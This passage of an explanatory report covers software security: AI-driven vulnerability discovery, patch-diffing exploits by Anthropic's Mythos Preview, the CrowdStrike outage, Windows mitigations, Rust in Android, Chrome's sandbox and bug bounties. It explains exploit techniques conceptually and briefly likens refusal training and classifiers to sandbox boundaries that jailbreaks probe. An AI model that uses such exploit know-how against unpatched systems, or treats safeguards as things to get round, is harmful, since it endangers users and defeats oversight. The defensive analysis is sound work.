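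Microsoft can assign paid engineers to its own code, but much open-source software depends on volunteers, and fixes there have not kept pace with reported flaws. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic replied that most of the 90-day period remained and that it expected many more patches soon. But on 2 November Anthropic's (2026) dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities and only 629 patches that the company knew of, or about one in eight.

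Outsiders are more critical. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) faulted Anthropic in June for withholding the details others would need to check its claims. In November, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's public list marked just 217 flaws as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes were new since September, while the list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings. The dashboard's figure for fixes is 629, but on either count most of the flaws remain open.

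The reports also vary in quality. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of the open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed 90.6 percent as real and 62.4 percent as serious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a scanner that leaves the checking to maintainers. When volunteers do the checking, false reports delay the repair of real flaws.

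So far attackers seem to have used very few of these discoveries. The industry assigned public identifiers to some 95,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, across all makers. By November CISA had added 217 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, or about one for every 440. VulnCheck could trace 442 of the discoveries to Anthropic and knew of two that had been exploited. These figures are a lower limit, because CISA lists a vulnerability only if somebody has noticed an attack on it, and attackers may exploit more of them later.

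The patches may be the larger danger, since anyone who compares the files before and after a monthly update can now learn about a thousand or so flaws. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, thinks AI is better at working backward from patches to the flaws they fix than at finding new flaws in software whose source is secret. He gave this as a reason attackers were using fewer zero-days.

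Anthropic tested its own models on this task. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. It also built eight complete exploits from 21 Windows kernel patches, at an average cost of about $2,000. The researchers estimated that it would have finished all eight before any computer on the Autopatch schedule received the update. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those.

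The tests were easier than a real attack in some ways. The Firefox exploits ran against one component rather than the whole browser, and the Windows exploits assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary account on the computer. A real attacker would also have to find victims and avoid detection. Still, writing exploits used to take long enough to give everyone weeks to update, and it now takes hours. Finding flaws in bulk makes software safer for people who install patches promptly, and Carlini and colleagues expect it to favor defenders in the long run. People who patch late face more published flaws and faster exploits, and owners of devices that get no patches are even worse off. Nobody has yet published a figure like Verizon's for the months since the surge, so it isn't clear whether people are installing patches faster to match.

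### The CrowdStrike outage

Installing every update automatically and immediately helps if attackers need only hours to write an exploit, but it can also go wrong, as it did for the American security company CrowdStrike on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon program watches companies' computers for signs of attack, and part of it runs inside the Windows kernel, where a crash stops the whole computer. To keep up with new attacks, CrowdStrike sent files of detection rules to all its customers at the same time, several times a day.

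One of that morning's files used 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it shouldn't have accessed, and Windows crashed, then crashed again on restarting. CrowdStrike's automatic checker for such files had a bug that let this one through. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by then. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand because they crashed before they could download the correction.

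The outage was an accident, but an attacker who got into the supplier could use the same kind of channel to send a malicious update just as fast. Customers could choose to stay a version or two behind on the Falcon program, but that setting did not apply to the rule files. CrowdStrike has since begun to release those in stages. If it had sent the faulty file to 1 percent of the computers first and watched for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The hour's delay would have reduced protection very little, so a supplier can deliver updates quickly without sending them to every computer at once.

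Subtler faults in a patch take longer to notice than a crash. In July 2026 Krebs on Security suggested that home users wait a few days before installing Microsoft's 570 fixes, because patches often make computers unstable and releasing so many at once probably made that more likely. Waiting is reasonable for a home computer that strangers can't reach directly. But an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview may now need less than a few days to break into a company's unpatched server on the open internet.

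## Memory errors: protections in Windows, new languages in Android

A patch protects only the people who install it, and only after somebody has found the flaw. Software makers therefore also tried to protect computers that still contained flaws. They concentrated on memory errors, which Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and WannaCry all exploited. For two decades Microsoft added protections to Windows that made these errors harder to exploit. Google did the same for Android, but from about 2019 it also shifted new Android code to languages that rule out most memory errors.

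### How a long name takes over a program

Suppose the web shop's programmer uses C, an old language common in both Windows and Android, to write the part that prints address labels. The programmer sets aside memory for a 20-character name but forgets to check the name's length. When a customer types 30 characters, C lets the program copy all of them, and the last ten overwrite whatever the program keeps next in memory, an error called a buffer overflow.

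Usually the program crashes. But the next stretch of memory may hold a return address, which records where the computer should continue when it has finished the label. An attacker can choose extra characters that replace this address, so the computer continues wherever the attacker wants. In the oldest attacks, the name contained the attacker's instructions, and the new address pointed to them.

The label program keeps the name on the stack, an area for the data of tasks in progress. Longer-lived data goes on the heap, where a program requests blocks of memory and later gives them back. A use-after-free is the mistake of using a block after giving it back. By then another part of the program may have filled the block with data from the attacker. Memory errors can also do damage without an attacker, as when CrowdStrike's Falcon tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20.

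About 70 percent of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft assigns a public identifier each year are memory errors, according to Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019). By then, Microsoft had spent 15 years on training, code reviews and automatic checks under its Security Development Lifecycle. Those measures may have reduced the number of flaws per line of code, but the share that were memory errors did not fall.

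### Protections in Windows

An exploit mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. In *Windows ISV Software Security Defenses*, Howard, Miller and colleagues (2010) told other software companies that the protections in Windows were "essentially free" and could turn a serious vulnerability into a crash, which is a nuisance but doesn't give the attacker control of the computer.

Microsoft's compiler offered stack canaries from 2002, about five years after a research compiler called StackGuard introduced the idea, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. The compiler adds code that places a secret random number between the customer's name and the return address, so an overflow that reaches the return address also overwrites the number. Before using the return address, the program checks the number and shuts down if it has changed. This slows a program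 by around 3 percent, so the compiler protects only the functions that seem to need it, typically fewer than one in ten.

The program checks the canary only when a function finishes, and attackers learned to act before then. Microsoft's *Software Defense* (2013) describes how they overwrote the address of the error-handling routine and then caused an error. Microsoft responded with a list of permitted routines, but any browser plug-in built without such a list left a gap. It then built a check into Windows itself. Canaries also miss a write that jumps over them or runs backward from the buffer. By 2013 attackers were exploiting only a handful of stack flaws and had mostly moved to the heap, where it is harder for automatic tools to track how a program uses each block.

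Microsoft added non-executable memory, which it calls Data Execution Prevention, to Windows XP in 2004. The processor does not run instructions from areas meant for data, so an attacker who gets instructions into the name field cannot run them. Attackers turned to return-oriented programming, in which they supply a series of return addresses, each pointing to a fragment of code already in the program. Together, the fragments do what the attacker wants.

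That requires knowing where the fragments are. Address space layout randomization, which Microsoft added in Windows Vista, loads programs at different places in memory each time the computer starts. Howard and colleagues warned that randomization and non-executable memory are effective only together. With randomization alone, an attacker can fill much of the memory with copies of the same instructions and jump almost anywhere. With non-executable memory alone, the fragments are at predictable addresses. Every component of a program must also be randomized, since one component at a fixed address may contain enough fragments for an attack.

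In 2008 Mark Dowd and Alexander Sotirov showed several ways around the combination in Internet Explorer. Microsoft's *Security Science* reported in March 2009 that the new version of the browser blocked one of them. Attackers can also get around the combination by finding a second memory error that lets them read memory instead of writing to it, so an attack that once needed one flaw now often needs two. Windows moves a component as one piece, so a single leaked address can reveal where the rest of that component is.

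Control-flow checks limit where a program can jump. Control Flow Guard, which reached Windows in 2014, compares the target of a function call with a list of valid targets and stops the program if the target isn't there, according to *Overview of Mitigations*. Apple went further in 2018 with processors that attach cryptographic signatures to addresses so that programs can detect forged ones. Attackers can still change a program's data without changing its path. In such a data-only attack, the program goes on executing as designed, according to Privacy Guides' *First Public Kernel Memory Exploit of on Apple's M5 Chip Found* (2026). For example, if the long name in the web shop overwrites the customer number instead of the return address, the program runs normally but prints an invoice for the wrong customer.

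Microsoft's figures suggest that all this made attacks harder. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* reports on a 2019 talk by Matt Miller, a Microsoft engineer who helped write the 2010 advice. Microsoft was fixing more flaws each year, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited had fallen steadily since 2010. Worms had become rare, and criminals relied more on tricking people. Newer mitigations probably explain only part of the decline, because sandboxes and the firewall in Windows XP also helped. The count also leaves out exploits that nobody noticed. Ben Hawkes, who led Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, thought that mitigations in browsers had stalled and that exploit writers were ahead.

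### Memory tags in Apple's processors

Memory tagging works earlier than the other protections, when a program touches the wrong memory. Under a specification the chip designer Arm published in 2019, the system gives each block of memory a secret tag, and the address the program uses for the block carries the same tag. The processor compares the two on every access. If the customer's name has tag 7 and the next block has tag 12, a character written past the end of the name into that block still carries tag 7, so the processor stops the write. When the program frees a block and the system reuses it, the block gets a new tag, which stops most use-after-free attacks.

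There are only 16 possible tags, so an attacker who guesses will be right about 6 percent of the time. A wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a record, so attackers do better to learn the tag first. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* cites research showing that the processors in Google's Pixel phones leak tags through small differences in timing. The system of that name, which Apple introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, includes defenses against such leaks and is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other processes. Google had offered tagging to users at high risk, who must turn it on themselves.

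Apple's in-house attackers had been trying to break the system since 2020. They tried to adapt exploits that spyware companies had used against iPhones, replacing the flaws that no longer worked with new ones, but could not get any of the exploits working again. They also tried recent flaws that seemed likely to survive the new protection. These tests were harder than replaying old attacks, but a company testing its own product has less reason to persist than a spyware company that has lost its income.

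In May 2026, about eight months after the launch, the security company Calif announced an exploit for a Mac with the same protection. It let a program running with an ordinary user's rights take full control of the computer. Calif found the flaws on 25 April with the help of Mythos Preview and had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit was a data-only attack, which an analysis by ironPeak, quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026), traced to a trusted kernel function that checked its inputs incorrectly. The function improperly overwrote the record of which user was running the program, but it used the right tag, so the tag check passed.

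Calif's attackers had to start with a program already running on the Mac, and needed two flaws and several specialists. According to the company, Mythos Preview found the flaws quickly because they were of a familiar type, but getting past the new protection took human expertise. Mitigations increase the time and skill an attack requires, and AI models have begun to reduce how much of each must come from people.

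### New Android code in safer languages

Microsoft (2019) defines memory safety as a property of languages in which every access to memory is well defined. Most modern languages have it because a supervising program keeps track of memory and reclaims blocks no longer in use. That takes too much time and memory for the core of an operating system. Rust, which began at the browser maker Mozilla, does most of this work before the program runs. Its compiler works out which part of the program owns each block and rejects code that might use a block after giving it back. Some checks still happen while the program runs, so the label program, if written in Rust, would stop at the twenty-first character instead of overwriting the memory next to it. Rust comes close to the error-eliminating compiler that Ross Anderson had mentioned, but only for code written in Rust.

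Android had far too much C and C++ to rewrite. From about 2019, Google's engineers wrote more and more of the new code in memory-safe languages (Rust, Java and Kotlin) and mostly left the old code alone, except to fix flaws. They also put effort into letting Rust and C++ work together, including a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation. The results appear in Google (2024) and in later figures from one of its engineers:

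| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android's vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76 percent |
| 2024 | 24 percent |
| 2025 | below 20 percent |

The number of memory errors fell along with their share of all vulnerabilities. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 for 2019 and a projected 36 for 2024. Dividing these by memory errors' share in each year gives totals of about 293 and 150 vulnerabilities, so other kinds rose from about 70 to 114. Android also grew over those years, so the rise doesn't show that programmers became more careless, but the safer languages did not reduce the other flaws.

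### Why old code becomes safer

The fall surprised people because most of Android was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google explains it by the age of the code. Programmers introduce most flaws in new or recently changed code, and people then find and fix them over the years. If the average flaw lasts λ years before somebody finds it, and each flaw is equally likely to turn up in any year, the share still hidden after *t* years is

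e^(−*t*/λ).

Google uses an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years. At that rate, e^(−2), or about 13.5 percent, of the flaws remain after five years, so new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A separate study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which reduce the factor to 3.4.

Suppose programmers add 100 memory errors a year to a system and people find 100 a year. If each error stays hidden for 2.5 years on average, about 250 are hidden at any time. If the programmers then switch to a safe language and add no more errors, about 34 will remain after five years, and people will be finding about 14 a year. This decline doesn't require rewriting the old code. A rewrite would also have been a poor use of effort, because it would have started with the code where flaws were already rarest.

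The formula may make old code look safer than it is, because it treats all flaws as equally easy to find. Hoare suspected that some errors hardly ever show up. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD had been there for 27 years, and even at the study's slower rate, only about one flaw in 700 should last that long. Hard-to-find flaws like this can remain in old code after the easy ones are gone, and AI models are now finding them cheaply. The Android update of November 2026 fixed 216 flaws. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), the worst was a heap overflow in the code that makes preview images, in a file whose copyright notice dates from 2017. An attacker may be able to use it to run code on a phone without the owner tapping anything, and about 44 percent of active Android devices run versions too old to get the fix. Google had not confirmed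 any attacks when it published the update.

### One near-miss in five million lines

Android now contains enough Rust to compare it with C and C++. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, puts the historical density of memory errors in Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. He describes the difference as more than a thousandfold, and the two figures differ by a factor of 5,000.

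An estimate from a single flaw is imprecise, but the difference between Rust and C or C++ is so large that this hardly matters. If flaws occur at random, one flaw in 5 million lines is compatible with a true density of up to about 1.1 per million lines (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). C and C++ would still have about 900 times as many. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Google's figure for the average lifetime of a flaw implies that half are found within about 1.7 years. Adjusting for this might double or triple the Rust estimate, which would still be far below the density in C and C++.

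Critics of Rust point out that programmers can mark blocks of code as "unsafe", which turns off some of the checks. Programs that control hardware or call C code often need this. About 4 percent of Android's Rust, or around 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If those lines had as many memory errors per line as C, they would contain about 200, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests the number is low because the blocks keep most of Rust's checks and reviewers look at them more closely.

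The one flaw was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding program. Google fixed it before any public release. Even if Google had shipped it, an attacker could not have used it on phones with Scudo, Android's standard memory allocator, which hands out blocks of memory. Scudo surrounds large blocks with guard pages, stretches of memory that no program may touch. An overflow that runs into a guard page crashes the program instead of silently corrupting data. The crash reports did not make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the engineers down, and Google has since fixed this. Phone makers are not yet required to use Scudo, so the same flaw might have been dangerous on some phones.

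Rust also saved Google's engineers time, whereas verified kernels had taken years to build. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent 25 percent less time in review. Engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Google's engineers chose which jobs to do in Rust, so the choice of jobs may explain some of the difference. Even so, a company that expects to save money needs much less persuading than Digital's customers did.

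### Fewer flaws and stronger layers

Vander Stoep argues that removing flaws makes every other protection work better. Attackers combine flaws to get past defenses, including those against memory errors, so a sound design can fail because attackers have so many flaws to choose from. Apple observes that memory errors are usually interchangeable, so an attacker who loses one to a patch can often substitute another if one exists. Each patch therefore hinders attackers more when flaws are scarce.

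Suppose an attack needs one usable flaw in each of three components, and an attacker has an even chance of finding one in each. The chance of finding all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If a safer language cuts the chance in each component to 5 percent, the chance of finding all three falls to 0.0125 percent, a thousandfold drop from a tenfold improvement in each component. This assumes that finding a flaw in one component doesn't make finding one in the next more likely, so the gain is smaller if all three use the same faulty code. The same reasoning supports leaving dangerous material out of an AI model's training data, because a jailbreak would then have less to extract.

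Attackers still use memory errors. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, of which about 32, or roughly 35 percent, were memory errors. This share can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 70 percent, because it covers many makers' products and only flaws exploited before a patch was available. Nearly half the zero-days were in products for businesses, such as network equipment and security appliances. Attackers often got into these by disguising commands as ordinary input or by exploiting missing permission checks. Both methods can be easier than exploiting a memory error.

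Browsers, which are better protected than most software, accounted for fewer than 10 percent of the 90 zero-days. Charrier and colleagues think hardening has worked, though attackers have also become better at hiding. Zero-days in phone operating systems rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because some attacks now combine three or more flaws. A rising count can therefore mean each attack takes more work.

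Rust's compiler would not catch the web shop's missing invoice check, because the program reads only memory it owns and shows a real invoice to a logged-in customer. Charrier and colleagues note that software makers find such flaws harder to detect because the software follows its designers' instructions.

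## Chrome's sandbox: limiting the damage of a flaw

Safer languages reduce flaws but never eliminate them, so software makers also plan for an attacker who exploits one. They split a program into parts, give the parts exposed to strangers as few permissions as possible, and rely on the operating system to keep the parts separate. Google's Chrome browser is the best-known example, but an earlier and much smaller program shows the idea more clearly.

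### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over the internet. On that computer, it checks passwords, proves the computer's identity with a secret key, and opens a session for each user. On Unix systems these jobs need the rights of the superuser, an account that can do anything. In early versions, the program that held those rights also read whatever strangers sent over the network, so someone with no account could exploit a memory error in it and take over the whole computer.

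In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) described dividing the work between two processes, which are running programs whose memory the operating system keeps apart. One, the monitor, keeps the superuser's rights. The other, the child, handles all the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused account, and in place of the computer's files it sees an empty directory that it can't write to. The child has to ask the monitor to do any job that needs special rights.

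The monitor accepts only a few kinds of request, and which ones depends on the stage of the login. For example, the child cannot request a password check until the monitor has looked up the user's name. If the child sends a request that isn't allowed at that stage, the monitor shuts down. The monitor's replies also reveal as little as possible. To prove the computer's identity, the child sends data to the monitor and gets back a signature, without ever receiving the secret key.

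An attacker who takes over the monitor still controls the whole computer. One who takes over the child before logging in gets no files or special rights, but can use up the computer's resources or connect to other programs on it that trust local connections. After a login, the child runs with the rights of the user who logged in, so a user who attacks it gains nothing new.

Adding privilege separation to OpenSSH took fairly little work. The programmers changed about 950 of its 44,000 lines and added about 3,000, and logging in took no noticeable extra time. About two-thirds of the code, including the outside libraries it uses, could then run without special rights. Provos and colleagues examined five earlier flaws that could have given an attacker superuser rights, and found that privilege separation would have contained them all. One was in an outside compression library, so reviewing OpenSSH's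 own code could not have found it. Privilege separation is now mandatory, according to the notes that come with OpenSSH.

### How Chrome divides its work

Google launched Chrome in 2008, building it from an open-source project called Chromium. Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, compared its design to privilege separation in OpenSSH. Firefox and Safari ran as single processes at the time, so an attacker who could run code in one of them usually got all the rights of the person using it. Chrome instead had a browser process that acted for the user and several renderers that acted for the web. Suppose a customer opens the web shop's home page:

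1. The browser process fetches the page from the network.
2. It passes the page to a renderer, which interprets the text, decodes the images and runs the page's scripts.
3. The renderer draws the finished page as a picture in memory and sends it back.
4. The browser process copies the picture into the window.

Interpreting web pages takes complicated code that handles untrusted data, and most browser flaws had been in that code. Chrome's designers kept this work out of the browser process, even for the small icon on a tab. The browser process downloaded the icon, sent it to a renderer to decode, and got back a plain grid of pixels.

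A renderer can't open the user's files, so when the user wants to upload a photo, the renderer has to send the browser process a message. The browser process shows the list of files, records which one the user picks, and lets the renderer upload only that file. Picking the file also grants permission, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate security prompt.

These checks would be useless if a hijacked renderer could ignore the browser process and go straight to the files. Chrome relies on the operating system to prevent that. Under the design rules in Chromium's *Sandbox*, developers must assume that the code inside the sandbox is malicious. On Windows, the sandbox combines these limits:

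- Windows decides whether a program may open a file by checking its token, a record of its user's identity and rights. The renderer's token fails almost every check.
- The renderer belongs to a group of processes, called a job, that may not start other programs or use the clipboard.
- It runs on a separate, invisible desktop, because Windows lets programs on the same desktop send one another messages without any security check.
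- It has the lowest of five integrity levels, so it cannot change anything that belongs to a higher one.

The integrity level mostly repeats what the other limits do, and the developers kept it as an extra layer in case another failed. Chrome also stops renderers from calling the part of the Windows kernel that manages windows and graphics, since a flaw there could let an attacker escape the sandbox.

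To estimate how much this would help, Barth and colleagues looked at 129 flaws that other browser makers had patched in the year to July 2008. Of these, 54 allowed an attacker to run code, and 38 of the 54, about 70 percent, were in parts that Chrome puts in the renderer. Another 11 were in parts that belong to the browser process, and the researchers couldn't classify the other five. Eight of the 11 came from passing input to the operating system without checking it. Some part of a browser has to pass that input, so sandboxing more of the browser would not have helped.

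Before the first release, the team found a flaw that tested the design. The renderer failed to check some of the addresses from which a page could include material, so a malicious page could ask for a file from the user's disk. The browser process blocked the request under its general rule against local files, which wasn't written with this flaw in mind. But it allowed requests for material from other websites.

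### Site isolation

In the 2008 design, a hijacked renderer could act as any website. It could get the cookies that keep a user logged in to a bank, and the passwords stored in the browser. The renderer itself enforced the rule that one site may not read another site's data, so an attacker who controlled the renderer could switch the rule off. The designers knowingly accepted this because separating sites would have broken many pages that combine material from several sites.

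Google was already working on the problem in January 2018, when researchers announced an attack called Spectre. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but running the instructions has changed which data is in the processor's fast memory, and a program can detect that by timing its own reads. A script on a web page could use this to read other data in the same process. The attack worked without any flaw in the browser, so fixing browser bugs would not stop it.

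*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) compares the possible responses. Browser makers made the clocks available to scripts less precise, but attackers could build their own. They also changed how the browser translated scripts into machine instructions, but this slowed some programs by up to 15 percent and still missed some forms of the attack. Google chose instead to separate the data by giving each renderer pages from only one site, so a bank's payment form inside a web shop's page runs in its own process. The browser process keeps a record of which site each renderer belongs to and rejects any request from the shop's renderer for the bank's cookies, even if the renderer identifies itself as the bank's.

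This took almost 450,000 lines of code and made Chrome use 9 to 13 percent more memory. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, version 67 made it standard for all sites on desktop computers, and version 77 made it standard on Android for sites that users log in to. Other sites on Android may still share a renderer because phones have less memory.

Reis and colleagues counted 94 reported flaws from 2014 to 2018 that let one site read another's pages. Site isolation contains flaws of this kind, with some gaps. Chrome received two reports of such flaws in the six months after it adopted site isolation, compared with nine in the six months before. These numbers are small, and researchers may have stopped looking for a kind of flaw that was no longer worth finding. Pages can still load images and scripts from other sites, so site isolation doesn't protect these, and some later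 flaws let attackers make Chrome put two sites in the same process.

### What an attacker has to break

Large parts of Chrome still run outside the sandbox. Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, a table last updated for version 128, lists the browser process as unsandboxed on every system, the network process on Windows, Linux and Android, and the graphics process on Android and most versions of Linux. On Android, the graphics process has the same rights as the browser process, according to Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design*. The sandbox also depends on the operating system, the device drivers and the processor. Other companies' software can weaken it, since some antivirus programs insert their own code into every process.

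An attack on a Chrome user usually begins when the user opens a malicious page. The page exploits a flaw in the renderer, often a memory error in the part that runs scripts, which lets the attacker run code there. That code can use one site's data, send messages to the browser process and make the few operating-system calls that the sandbox allows. To read the user's files or install spyware, the attacker needs another flaw, in the browser process, the graphics software or the operating system. On a phone, the attacker may need a third to control the whole device. Security specialists call this series of exploits an exploit chain.

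Before 2015, one flaw was enough to steal a user's secrets from other websites, according to Google (2022). After site isolation, the company wrote, "a single bug is almost never sufficient to do anything really bad." An attacker must find a chain of flaws and exploit them in sequence, and Google can break the chain by patching any one of them. The attacker can then look for a replacement, but a renderer flaw is probably easier to replace than a sandbox escape.

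The sandbox also protects users while they wait for a patch. A researcher reported a flaw in Chrome's script engine on 4 August 2026, and Google released the fix on 3 September, by which time an exploit was already in use, according to Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (2026). A second flaw in the same engine followed almost the same course, according to Help Net Security's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026). Each flaw let an attacker run code only inside the sandbox. Google hasn't published what the attackers did next, so outsiders can't tell whether they could also escape the sandbox.

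### What attackers did in 2025

Browser flaws made up fewer than 10 percent of the 90 exploited zero-days in Google's review of 2025, a marked drop from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues also examined how attackers had escaped browser sandboxes that year. None of the methods was "generic to the browser sandbox itself", meaning that it would work on any system. Each depended on a particular operating system or graphics chip. The researchers recovered two chains of three flaws each. One combined flaws in Chrome's renderer, the software for Mali graphics chips and the Linux kernel. The other combined flaws in the renderer and two pieces of software for Qualcomm's graphics chips.

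Chrome's own code was partly at fault in these escapes. One on Windows worked because Chrome's message system failed to check a special Windows value, and Google fixed the Mali flaw by adding a check to Chrome's graphics code. The finding therefore means that attackers needed a different escape for each kind of device, which raises their costs, not that the sandbox was free of flaws.

The classification also affects the 10 percent figure. According to the Russian magazine Xakep's *В Google Chrome устранили еще одну уязвимость нулевого дня* (2026), Google fixed eight exploited zero-days in Chrome in 2025. "Fewer than 10 percent" of 90 allows at most eight for all browsers together, so unless no other browser had any, the review probably counted some of Chrome's flaws under another heading, such as operating systems. By 8 September 2026, Google had fixed seven more.

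Charrier and colleagues' warning about better hiding casts more doubt on the falling share than on the evidence about escapes. If attackers hide better, researchers could see fewer attacks, but that wouldn't obviously make the attacks they do see longer and more specialized.

### A security kernel without the proof

Like a security kernel, Chrome's browser process leaves most of the work to complicated, untrusted code and checks that code's requests. Chromium's developers considered it "nearly impossible" to reason about all of Chrome's code together, so they wanted the sandbox to guarantee what a piece of code can't do, whatever its input. The 1972 Air Force panel had wanted a kernel for much the same reason.

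But Chrome doesn't meet the panel's requirements. The browser process doesn't check every access, because a renderer can still call the operating system directly, and Chrome relies on Windows or Linux to check those calls. The browser process is also large. In 2008 it had about 700,000 lines, roughly 80 times as many as the verified kernel seL4, and the panel had judged GCOS, a smaller system, too big to analyze. Nobody has proved the browser process correct, and Google fixes its flaws as they appear. The release of 8 September 2026 fixed 230 flaws across the browser, five of them critical.

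Chrome's designers did not prove the sandbox secure, but they kept the customers that the verified kernels had lost. They required the sandbox to be invisible to websites, ran more than 10,000 compatibility tests, and visited the 500 most popular sites themselves to fix whatever didn't work. Several research browsers of the time separated sites more strictly but could not display much of the existing web. Users of ADEPT-50 had found their own files locked, whereas Chrome's users did not need to know that the sandbox existed. Google could add site isolation ten years later, when the need was greater and it had worked out how to keep pages working.

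### What containment requires

A boundary contains a flaw only if something other than the flawed part enforces it. Before site isolation, Chrome's renderer both ran the attacker's page and enforced the rule that kept sites from reading each other's data, so a single flaw in the renderer could defeat that rule. Site isolation moved enforcement to the browser process and the operating system. Refusal training in a language model is like the older arrangement, and a separate classifier is closer to the newer one, provided that inputs that get past the model don't also get past the classifier.

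A sandbox also protects only what is outside it. Charrier and colleagues describe attackers who sent malicious images to owners of Samsung phones. A Samsung service that scans the phone's pictures decoded the images itself, with no inner sandbox, and one memory error gave the attackers control of the service. They didn't need to break out of it, because it could already access every photo and video on the phone, which was what they wanted. Samsung could have limited the damage by decoding each image in a separate process that had access to nothing else, as Chrome does with the icon on a tab.

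Sometimes no such split is possible. The web shop's invoice page has to read invoices, so a sandbox around it would not stop it from showing one to the wrong customer. A language model that explains how to make a weapon does harm through its answer, and the developer can't block all its answers without closing the service. A sandbox is more useful when a model runs programs or controls a computer, because the developer can limit which files and networks it can reach.

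## Bug bounties, from software flaws to AI jailbreaks

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Google offers one for Chrome, covering the flaws that the browser's sandbox is meant to contain. Bounties let a company draw on thousands of testers and pay only those who find something. OpenAI and Anthropic now make similar offers for jailbreaks.

### From Netscape to Google

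Netscape, whose Navigator was then the leading web browser, announced its "Bugs Bounty" in October 1995. The top prize was $1,000 for a severe security bug in the test version of Navigator 2.0, according to Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995). Less serious bugs earned merchandise, and only the first person to report a bug could win. The idea spread slowly. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, began paying $500 for critical flaws nine years later, according to Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (2021).

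Google followed in 2010 with $1,337 per flaw. Around then, Microsoft's executives vowed never to pay for bug reports because the company received several hundred thousand a year for free, according to Luta Security, a consultancy whose founder later started Microsoft's first bounties. Platforms such as HackerOne then made bounties practical for smaller organizations by receiving reports, passing on payments and tracking each hunter's reliability.

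Google paid $17.1 million in bug bounties in 2025, about a fifth of the $81.6 million it had paid over 15 years, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. More than 700 people shared the money. Chrome accounted for over $3.7 million, including rewards of $250,000 for complete attacks that escaped the sandbox.

### How a report becomes a payment

Suppose the web shop opens a bounty program. It first publishes a scope, the list of things that hunters may attack. The shop's own website is on the list, but the bank that handles its payments is not. Google's scope for its browser is wide. The *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* invite reports of any security bug, including bugs in versions that most users haven't received yet.

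A hunter who suspects the invoice flaw opens two accounts and uses one to read the other's invoice, which proves the flaw without exposing a stranger's data. The hunter's report lists these steps. Someone at the shop then checks the report, a step called triage, and makes sure nobody has reported the same flaw before. The shop pays according to the damage the flaw could do. The hunter keeps quiet until the patch is out or the usual 90-day deadline passes. Without a deadline, the shop could pay for silence and never fix the flaw.

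### What the money buys

Companies had little evidence on whether bug bounties were worth the cost until *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of rewards and security advisories from Chrome and Firefox. The daily costs come from SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
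|---|---|---|
| Rewards paid | 501 | 190 |
| Total cost | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Share of patched flaws that came from the program | 28 percent | 24 percent |
| Average cost per day | $485 | $658 |

The researchers estimated that one browser developer cost about $500 a day, so each bounty program cost roughly as much as one more employee. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in Chrome's stable releases, while its most productive in-house researcher found 263 flaws. Mozilla paid a fixed $3,000 per bounty, whereas Google mostly paid $500 or $1,000 and occasionally up to $10,000. Google got more than twice as many reports per dollar, although the browsers differed in other ways too.

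The comparison makes the programs look slightly cheaper than they were. Firefox's 190 rewards at $3,000 each make up the whole $570,000, so that total leaves out the cost of staff to read the reports, including the invalid ones that every program receives. Most bounty hunters had received only one reward, and the work seldom paid as much as a full-time job. Finifter and colleagues also warned that bounties work best for famous software, which many people want to attack.

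### Do flaws run out?

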